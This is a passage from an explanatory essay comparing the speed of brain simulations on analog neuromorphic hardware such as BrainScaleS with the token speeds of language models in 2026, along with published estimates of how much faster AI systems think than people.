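Researchers are now aiming for S = 100, which would let them simulate a day of learning in under 15 minutes. Each timestep could then take only 1 microsecond. A message over a modern InfiniBand link, a fast connection between the nodes of a supercomputer, takes half a microsecond, and over an older one it takes 5. Senk and colleagues think conventional processors and GPUs will struggle to reach even S = 10 without much better algorithms, but they consider 100 plausible for FPGAs and similar dedicated hardware.

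Their forecast assumes that speed rises with the number of transistors that fit on a chip, which quadruples when the transistors are half as wide. By that rule, neuroAIx would need chips from a 12.5-nanometre manufacturing process instead of its 28-nanometre one. Such chips have existed for years. The links between the chips would also have to be about five times faster. BrainScaleS, which uses analog circuits in place of the calculations, already runs a reduced version of the microcircuit at S = 10,000.

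## Analog chips that run neurons faster than life

BrainScaleS is a series of brain-inspired machines built at Heidelberg University. Each of their neurons is an electrical circuit whose voltage rises and falls like the voltage across a biological neuron's membrane, but much faster.

### A circuit that obeys the membrane equation

Schmitt, Klähn and colleagues (2017), in *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop*, call this approach "physical modeling". The simple neurons in the microcircuit model follow an equation for the flow of charge, and a suitable electrical circuit follows the same one:

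C × dV/dt = −g × (V − V₀) + I

V is the voltage across the membrane, dV/dt is how fast it changes, V₀ is its resting value and I is the incoming current. C is the capacitance, and g is the conductance, which measures how easily charge leaks away. When no current arrives, the voltage drifts back to rest with a time constant of

τ = C ÷ g

A smaller capacitor holds less charge at a given voltage, and a higher conductance drains it sooner, so both make the neuron faster.

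The microcircuit model gives each neuron a capacitance of 250 picofarads and a time constant of 10 milliseconds, which implies a conductance of 25 nanosiemens. *An Accelerated LIF Neuronal Network Array for a Large Scale Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic* (Aamir, Stradmann and colleagues, 2018) describes a silicon neuron with a capacitor of 2.36 picofarads, about 106 times smaller. If its conductance is 236 nanosiemens, about 9.4 times larger, the time constant falls to 10 microseconds and S is 1,000. A time constant of 1 microsecond would give an S of 10,000.

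Every other time constant has to shrink by the same factor. In *An Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Hardware System Emulating NMDA- and Calcium-Based Non-Linear Dendrites* (2017), where S is 1,000, the effect of a spike at a synapse fades with a time constant of about 2 microseconds instead of 2 milliseconds.

In the circuit that Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020) describe in *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing*, a spike arrives as a digital signal that carries its sender's address. Each synapse that matches the address sends a current pulse, typically 4 nanoseconds long, down a wire it shares with the neuron's other synapses. The height of the pulse depends on the synapse's weight. The neuron's capacitor charges, and when its voltage crosses a threshold, the circuit emits a new digital spike and resets the capacitor.

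All the neurons do this continuously and at the same time, without timesteps, so S doesn't depend on how many neurons the network has or how often they fire.

The high speed was partly a by-product of other design choices. According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), the BrainScaleS engineers used small capacitors to fit more neurons and synapses on each wafer, and ran their transistors at higher currents to make the circuits more precise. Both choices also shorten the circuits' time constants, which makes the neurons run faster.

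### A year of activity in 53 minutes

Manufacturers make chips on silicon discs called wafers, which they normally cut into separate chips. BrainScaleS-1 uses a whole 20-centimetre wafer, with its 384 chips wired together. One wafer has room for about 200,000 neurons and 43 million synapses.

In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) ran a reduced version of the cortical microcircuit on this machine at S = 10,000 for 53 minutes, which corresponds to 368 days of biological time. At S = 22.7, the digital record, simulating the same period would take more than two weeks.

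The wafer version has only 7,712 neurons, a tenth of the original number, and 2.37 million synapses, less than 1 per cent of the original 300 million. Most of this drop in synapses comes from having fewer neurons. With a tenth of the neurons and the same probability that any two are connected, each neuron has a tenth of the inputs, so the total number of synapses falls to about a hundredth. The wafer also could not route all the remaining connections. Judging by the published numbers, this removed another 15 to 20 per cent of them.

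Schmidt and colleagues strengthened the remaining synapses to make up for the lost input. They replaced the random spikes from outside the network with a constant current. They also lengthened the synaptic responses because the circuits could not produce ones as short as the original model requires. As a result, part of the network ran less than 10,000 times faster than that model.

To check the result, they simulated the reduced network in NEST, a standard program for conventional computers, and compared the firing rates of its eight groups of neurons over 9 seconds of biological time. They call the wafer's behaviour "comparable" but give no measure of the error. The reference simulation included most of the adjustments made for the wafer, so the comparison tests how well the wafer ran the reduced network, not how closely that network resembles the full one. The firing rates were still stable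 after the simulated year, as one would expect, since the synapses could not change and the network could not learn.

The wafer's lead over digital machines is much smaller in throughput. It handled 162 billion synaptic events a second, compared with 19 billion for the FPGA cluster neuroAIx. Schmidt and colleagues didn't measure the wafer's power draw. They assume 2 kilowatts, which gives 12 nanojoules per synaptic event, close to the 13 nanojoules of the best digital run, but they expect the actual draw to be considerably lower. The system should draw at most 2 kilowatts, when all 43 million synapses receive 40 spikes a second. Schmitt and colleagues estimate that it uses about 0.1 nanojoules per event under that load.

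Short experiments are no faster than real time overall. Loading a network for the first time takes about a minute. After that, changing the weights and inputs and running 10 seconds of biological time takes about 10 seconds, of which the neurons need only a millisecond. Getting data out is also difficult. In a second network with high firing rates, Schmidt and colleagues recorded only 30 neurons because the links off the wafer could not carry all the spikes.

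### Learning to play Pong

BrainScaleS-2 runs at S = 1,000, and a small digital processor beside the neurons can change the synapses while the network is active. In *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2019) tested a prototype with 32 neurons and 1,024 synapses on a simple version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to follow a ball.

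In each round, the chip sends spikes that indicate which of 32 columns the ball is in. Each neuron stands for one column, and the paddle moves towards the column whose neuron fires most. The closer that column is to the ball, the larger the reward. If the reward was better than expected, the processor then strengthens the synapses that helped cause the spikes, and if it was worse, the processor weakens them.

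A round covers 200 milliseconds of biological time and takes about 0.4 milliseconds. The neurons take 0.22 milliseconds, and the processor spends the other 0.18 on learning and the game. The network alone therefore runs about 900 times faster than life, and the whole loop about 500 times faster. Even if the neurons took no time, the processor's 0.18 milliseconds would limit the speedup S to about 1,100.

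The researchers ran the same task on one core of an ordinary processor. Each round took about 50 milliseconds, which was more than a hundred times slower than the chip but still four times faster than life. Most of that time went into learning calculations that the researchers had not optimised for speed. Simulating the neurons took only 1.2 milliseconds, or 4.3 with added noise, which gives an S of between 47 and 167 for that part of the work. With so few neurons, the analog circuits were only 5 to 20 times faster than software at this simulation.

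The difference in energy was larger. The chip drew 57 milliwatts and used about 23 microjoules per round, including learning. The ordinary processor used at least 29 millijoules for the neurons alone, over a thousand times as much.

Fifty thousand rounds took 25 seconds on the chip and 40 minutes in software, and would take nearly three hours in biological time. By the end, the chip could catch the ball in about 93 per cent of columns. Unlike the year-long run on the wafer, this experiment shows a network improving at a task hundreds of times faster than in biological time, although the task was very simple.

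### Why the second generation is slower

Synapses on BrainScaleS-1 follow one built-in learning rule, which depends on the timing of spikes in the neurons on either side. Schemmel and colleagues call this the system's main shortcoming. To make learning more flexible, the designers wanted a programmable processor on each chip. It would have taken too much space at the first generation's feature size of 180 nanometres, so they moved to 65 nanometres.

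S fell from 10,000 to 1,000, and the only reason Friedmann, Schemmel and colleagues (2016) give in *Demonstrating Hybrid Learning in a Flexible Neuromorphic Hardware System* is that they fixed the speedup at 1,000 "to simplify the calibration" of the analog circuits. They add that every component must handle a thousand times the data rate of a real-time system, and that software can't process individual spikes at this speed. Each synapse therefore has its own analog circuit that measures spike timing, and the processor reads the accumulated result from time to time.

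The time these readings take may have been another reason. Converting the measurements from one row of synapses into digital form takes 560 nanoseconds, so their planned array of 256 rows would take 143 microseconds at the same rate. Each synapse could then change about seven times per second of biological time at S = 1,000, but only 0.7 times at S = 10,000. An earlier study they cite found that one learning task needed at least one update per second.

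### Spikes between chips

A full BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses. Larger networks must span several chips, and the links between chips do not speed up along with the neurons.

In *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025) connected four chips through FPGAs. A spike took 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to travel from one chip to another. At S = 1,000, this corresponds to about a millisecond in the brain, similar to a slow synaptic delay. Ilmberger and Schemmel consider this delay the most important thing to improve, and note that users can lower S if a network can't tolerate it.

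They plan to put 24 chips in one case and expect that a rack could connect at least 120 chips, which would have about 61,000 neurons and 15 million synapses. Signals between cases would take roughly another 0.4 microseconds. A 120-chip rack would still have fewer neurons than the original microcircuit and only about a twentieth of its synapses.

Direct links without FPGAs should be much faster. In *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*, Heinemann and Schemmel (2026) designed a small routing chip that would sit beside each BrainScaleS-2 chip and pass spikes to its neighbours. In simulation, each hop takes at least 16 nanoseconds. Nobody has built the system yet, and Heinemann and Schemmel expect some added delay from a router that can send spikes to selected chips.

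The table converts these delays into the biological time that passes while they last.

| Process on BrainScaleS-2 | Clock time | At S = 1,000 | At S = 10,000 | At S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pulse from a synapse | 4 ns | 0.004 ms | 0.04 ms | 4 ms |
| One hop in the 2026 design | 16 ns | 0.016 ms | 0.16 ms | 16 ms |
| Reading one row of synapses for learning | 560 ns | 0.56 ms | 5.6 ms | 560 ms |
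| Spike between chips through FPGAs | 0.9–1.3 µs | 0.9–1.3 ms | 9–13 ms | 900–1,300 ms |

Heavy spike traffic is a further problem because an analog network keeps running while spikes are delayed, so they arrive at the wrong moment in its biological time. A digital simulation with too many spikes to deliver can take longer over the timestep and still produce the correct result. Heinemann and Schemmel expect the system to drop spikes when a link is congested. They argue that real synapses are unreliable too and that a brain-like network should cope with small losses.

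Their link can carry at most about a billion spikes a second. At S = 1,000, a chip whose neurons each fire twice per second of biological time sends out about a million spikes a second, which leaves ample room for traffic from other chips. At S = 1,000,000, that chip alone would fill the link.

### Neurons that differ from each other

Analog neurons on the same chip differ from one another because tiny variations in manufacturing change the properties of their transistors. Aamir and colleagues set a group of neurons to a time constant of 10 microseconds and found a standard deviation of 41 per cent, which fell to 4.5 per cent after they calibrated each neuron individually. On BrainScaleS-1, the variation after calibration is typically about 10 per cent. Heat and interference between circuits add random noise, so the same neuron can also respond differently to the same input.

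A network can learn to compensate for this. Schmitt and colleagues trained a network in ordinary software to recognise five handwritten digits and copied it to BrainScaleS-1. They then repeatedly measured how the wafer responded and adjusted the weights. After dozens of these steps, the wafer was nearly as accurate as the software. It took a tenth of a millisecond per image, equivalent to one second in a brain.

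Wunderlich and colleagues showed that learned weights can depend closely on the hardware. They trained a network to play Pong on uncalibrated neurons, then randomly swapped the neurons while keeping the weights. The share of columns in which the network could catch the ball fell from 85 to 47 per cent, and further training brought it back to 81. Random noise helped the chip learn by making the network try different moves, and a simulation without noise did no better than chance.

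Retraining works if the goal is to perform a task. It is less suitable for emulating a particular person, because that person's synaptic weights would have to produce the right behaviour on circuits they were not adapted to. Careful calibration would reduce this problem, but nobody knows how much variation an emulated mind could tolerate.

The circuits also limit which neurons a chip can imitate. Users can adjust the settings of the built-in model but can't replace it, whereas changing the model in a digital simulation only takes a new program. Within that limit, users can add detail without lowering S. On BrainScaleS-2, they can join several neuron circuits into one branched neuron whose dendrites do some processing of their own, though this leaves fewer neurons on the chip.

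### Faster neurons and larger networks

BrainScaleS-1 runs its neurons 10,000 times faster than biological ones, with one eleven-millionth as many neurons as a human brain. It does this with manufacturing technology introduced in 1999, so the much lower speeds of digital simulations are not due to a limit of silicon. This result isn't a test of Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 10,000, because they assume serial switchings that an analog neuron doesn't have.

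The neuron circuits could run faster still. The shortest time constant that Aamir and colleagues measured was about 0.35 microseconds, or S = 29,000 relative to a biological membrane with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. They estimate that the smallest capacitor setting would give 0.08 microseconds, or S = 125,000. The synapse circuits on the same chip are slower, with time constants of at least 1.24 microseconds. At S = 1,000,000, the membrane's time constant would have to be 10 nanoseconds, only two and a half times as long as a single current pulse from a synapse. A million-fold analog neuron would therefore need a new design throughout, not just a smaller capacitor.

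Size is the greater obstacle. Emulating a human brain with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would take 2.3 million to 23 million BrainScaleS-1 wafers. At 2 kilowatts each, the wafers would draw 4.6 to 46 gigawatts at S = 10,000.

Each synapse on the BrainScaleS-2 prototype that Friedmann and colleagues describe takes up 94 square micrometres, so a brain's worth would cover 9,400 to 94,000 square metres of silicon. A square of that area would be 97 to 307 metres wide. For a 1-millisecond connection across it, signal travel time alone would limit S to about 2,000 at the smaller width and 650 at the larger. Heinemann and Schemmel point out that the analog parts gain less from newer manufacturing processes than digital circuits do, so smaller transistors would shrink this machine less than a digital one.

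## How fast AI systems in use think

Language models can write essays and repair computer programs, which none of these neural simulations can do. They also run on gigahertz chips, so the speed of language models can be compared with that of people doing the same work. This comparison bears on Drexler's and Yudkowsky and Soares's claims about AI, but much less on Bostrom's emulations, because a language model doesn't copy a brain and no part of its running time corresponds to a second of biological time. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent of S is the time a person needs for a task divided by the time the system needs.

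### One token at a time

A token averages about three quarters of an English word. To produce one, the chip passes numbers representing the text so far through all of the model's layers in order. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one and adds it to the input for the next pass.

AI systems read faster than they write, because the chip has the whole text from the start and can process all its tokens in parallel. In the test of Mixtral described earlier, a B200 processed 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, in 12.3 milliseconds. A person who reads 240 words a minute would need over six minutes, about 31,000 times as long. The model reads the text in a single pass, but it needs one pass per token for anything it has to work out step by step in writing.

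### What limits the time per token

*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates how fast a company could run a language model for one user if it divided the work among many GPUs. Two delays matter most. The first is the time the GPUs take to read the model's weights from memory, which they must do on every pass. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 GPU can read 3.3 terabytes a second, so one H100 would need 42 milliseconds per token, even if all the weights fitted into its memory. Dividing the weights among N GPUs divides this time by N.

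The second delay is communication. When several GPUs share a matrix multiplication, each has only part of the result, and they must combine the parts before the next multiplication. Erdil counts four successive multiplications per layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so it needs 320 of these exchanges for every token. If a message between neighbouring GPUs takes a microsecond, the time per token is roughly

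layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + size of the weights ÷ (N × memory bandwidth)

More GPUs shorten the second term but lengthen the first. With 8 GPUs, the formula gives about 155 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B. The speed peaks at about 234 tokens a second with 26 GPUs and falls to about 160 with 100. Without the communication delay, an operator could quadruple the speed for every doubling of the cost per token.

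Larger models are slower. The same formula gives a maximum of 966 tokens a second for Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, and 56 for GPT-4, based on unofficial reports of its design. As a rule of thumb, a model with four times as many weights runs at half the speed. The number of layers affects speed more than their width does, because every layer adds another set of exchanges.

Better chips make models only modestly faster. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of the paper, speed grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes a model about 26 per cent faster. Erdil's more detailed calculation includes fixed delays, such as the 6.8 microseconds it takes to start each exchange. For Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights, it gives a top speed of 105 tokens a second on the 2017 V100 GPU, 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100.

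Speculative decoding partly gets around the serial chain. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping only those before the first one it rejects. The method doesn't change the large model's output probabilities. If each drafted token has an 80 per cent chance of passing, a draft of five yields about 3.4 tokens per pass. The small model also takes time, and the overall speedup for a large model is roughly a factor of two.

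### Speeds in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists independently measured speeds for a single user. In early November 2026, the ten entries with the highest intelligence scores ran at 56 to 139 tokens a second. At their highest effort settings, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ran at 89, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 94 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 67. The two fastest models on the list, Celeris-1 at 1,581 and Mercury 2.5 at 1,178, have no intelligence score.

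Specialised hardware is about ten times faster. Cerebras makes processors the size of a whole wafer, which keep memory close to the cores and avoid many of the exchanges between chips. Artificial Analysis' *Cerebras* lists about 1,750 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b, an open model by OpenAI, compared with 204 on the general leaderboard. *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark* (Miller, 2026) reports 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion weights. This is 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU service.

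A more capable model also runs on this hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced speeds of up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, up to 14 times its standard speed. This is the company's own figure, and only selected customers had access. Well-tuned GPUs can narrow the gap. In 2025, Cerebras published independent results for Llama 4 Maverick showing 2,522 tokens a second on its own machine and 1,038 on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

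The fastest chip, the HC1 from the startup Taalas, can run only one model because Taalas builds the model's weights permanently into the silicon. Taalas measured over 17,000 tokens a second for Llama 3.1 8B on it, while Itdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* gives 594 for a B200. The model is small and dates from July 2024. Willison (2026) notes in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that the chip stores each weight in only 3 or 6 bits, which can make the answers worse.

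At 17,000 tokens a second, each token takes 59 microseconds. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a layer takes about 1.8 microseconds, which is less time than two GPUs need to start an exchange. If one layer did the work of one 5-millisecond neural step, the chip would be about 2,700 times faster than the brain, and a 100-layer model running at 75 tokens a second would be about 38 times faster than the brain. Nobody has shown that a layer and a neural step do comparable work, but the difference between the two machines supports the engineer's argument against judging dedicated circuits by the speed of a GPU.

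People speak at about 150 words a minute, read at about 240 and type at about 50. The table compares these rates with the speeds above.

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Words per second | Compared with speech | Compared with reading | Compared with typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary service | 67 | 50 | 20× | 13× | 60× |
| Claude Opus 5.5, ordinary service | 94 | 71 | 28× | 18× | 85× |
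| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras (company's figure) | 750 | 560 | 225× | 140× | 675× |
| gpt-oss-120b on Cerebras | 1,750 | 1,300 | 525× | 330× | 1,600× |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas (company's figure) | 17,000 | 12,750 | 5,100× | 3,200× | 15,000× |

For the ten leading entries on ordinary services, S is therefore between about 10 and 125, depending on the model and the human activity. Specialised hardware raises it to several hundred for capable models and to several thousand for a small, old one. Epoch AI says operators used to consider 10 tokens a second fast enough because it matched human reading speed, but 10 tokens a second is 450 words a minute, nearly twice the usual reading speed.

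### Why tokens are a poor unit of thought

Most leading models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users often can't see it. On the *LLM Leaderboard*, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting takes 356 seconds to deliver a 500-token answer, although it generates 67 tokens a second. Its answer therefore averages about 63 words a minute, a little faster than an ordinary typist. Claude Opus 5.5 takes 633 seconds, or about 36 words a minute. At its lowest effort setting, Astra finishes in 12.5 seconds, so the amount of reasoning can change one model's answer time on one chip by a factor of 28.

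The typist's rate leaves out thinking time too. A person might need an hour to produce a difficult answer of 375 words, which would make the model about ten times faster. Only timing both on the same task would settle the matter. Models also take much longer on whole tasks than on single answers. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* gives an average of 19.1 minutes per task in its intelligence index.

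Models also differ in how much they achieve per token. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same intelligence score, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 78,000. At the speeds on the November leaderboard, Astra would generate its tokens in about 7 minutes at 67 a second, while Fable would take about 19 minutes despite being slightly faster, at 70 a second.

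Fast models can also do worse work. OpenAI claimed a speed of 1,000 tokens a second for one of its coding models. Willison asked that model to draw a pelican on a bicycle and compared the picture with one from the regular GPT-5.3 Codex, which was much slower but drew a far better pelican. One picture is weak evidence, but the trade-off between speed and quality is familiar. Erdil, commenting on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, pointed out that GPT-3.5 produced tokens faster than GPT-4, and that a model can always be made faster by using fewer layers if its users accept lower quality.

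Another commenter there suggested that whenever a machine-learning system reaches human level at a task, it can also do the task significantly faster than a person. Erdil countered that in 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best players only if given far more time to think. Those programs weren't machine-learning systems, so the example doesn't refute the suggestion as worded, but it does show that a program can match human quality without exceeding human speed.

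### Fast minds and many copies

Operators usually use extra hardware to serve more users rather than to answer each one faster. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, reports 163 tokens a second for Qwen 3.5 397B when it handles a single request, while the general leaderboard lists 59 for the same model. In one setup Erdil calculates, eight H100s run Llama 3.1 405B for 58 users at once, producing 61 tokens a second for each user and about 3,500 in total.

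In July 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner described using about 50 AI workflows at once to port 535,496 lines of code (rewrite them for a different language or system) in 11 days. That is about 48,700 lines a day for the project and 970 for each workflow. If a programmer working alone could port 500 lines a day, which is only a guess, the project ran about a hundred times faster than that, but each workflow was only about twice as fast.

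An estimate based on token speed alone would have been much lower. At about 10 tokens per line, the finished code contains some 5.4 million tokens, which a single model generating 70 tokens a second could produce in 21 hours. The project used up to 550 workflow-days, over 600 times as long. Some of that time must have gone into reading the old code, reasoning, running tests and correcting mistakes, and some workflows may have been idle.

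Fifty workflows can still finish a port sooner than one, because much of a large program divides into files that they can rewrite independently.

### Published estimates

The best-known estimate comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He wrote that a powerful AI could absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this on the systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds. He added that larger models tend to run more slowly and better chips tend to speed them up, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out.

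Two years later, that still seems about right. At 67 tokens a second, GPT-6 Astra writes a 500-word page in 10 seconds once its hidden reasoning is done. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei kept the range of 10 to 100. When he imagined a country of such AIs, he assumed they would take ten cognitive actions for every one a person takes. Both essays describe millions of fast copies, and in the first he warned that the physical world and other software could slow them down.

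Erdil made a similar estimate for 2024 in the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. He equated a model's 50 tokens a second with about 20 words a second and compared this with a fast typist's one word a second, which makes the model 20 times faster. At the usual three quarters of a word per token, the model would be nearly 40 times faster.

He nevertheless denied, on the basis of computing capacity, that language models think faster than people in any meaningful sense. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and a large model needs 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token, the brain has enough capacity to produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. But that figure is a throughput, and nobody can speak or write nearly that fast.

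All these estimates are far below the 10,000-fold speedup that Yudkowsky and Soares consider possible on current hardware. Even GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras, at 225 times the speed of speech, would have to run about 44 times faster to reach it. The Taalas chip comes within a factor of two by the same measure, but it runs a model far less capable than a person at most intellectual work.
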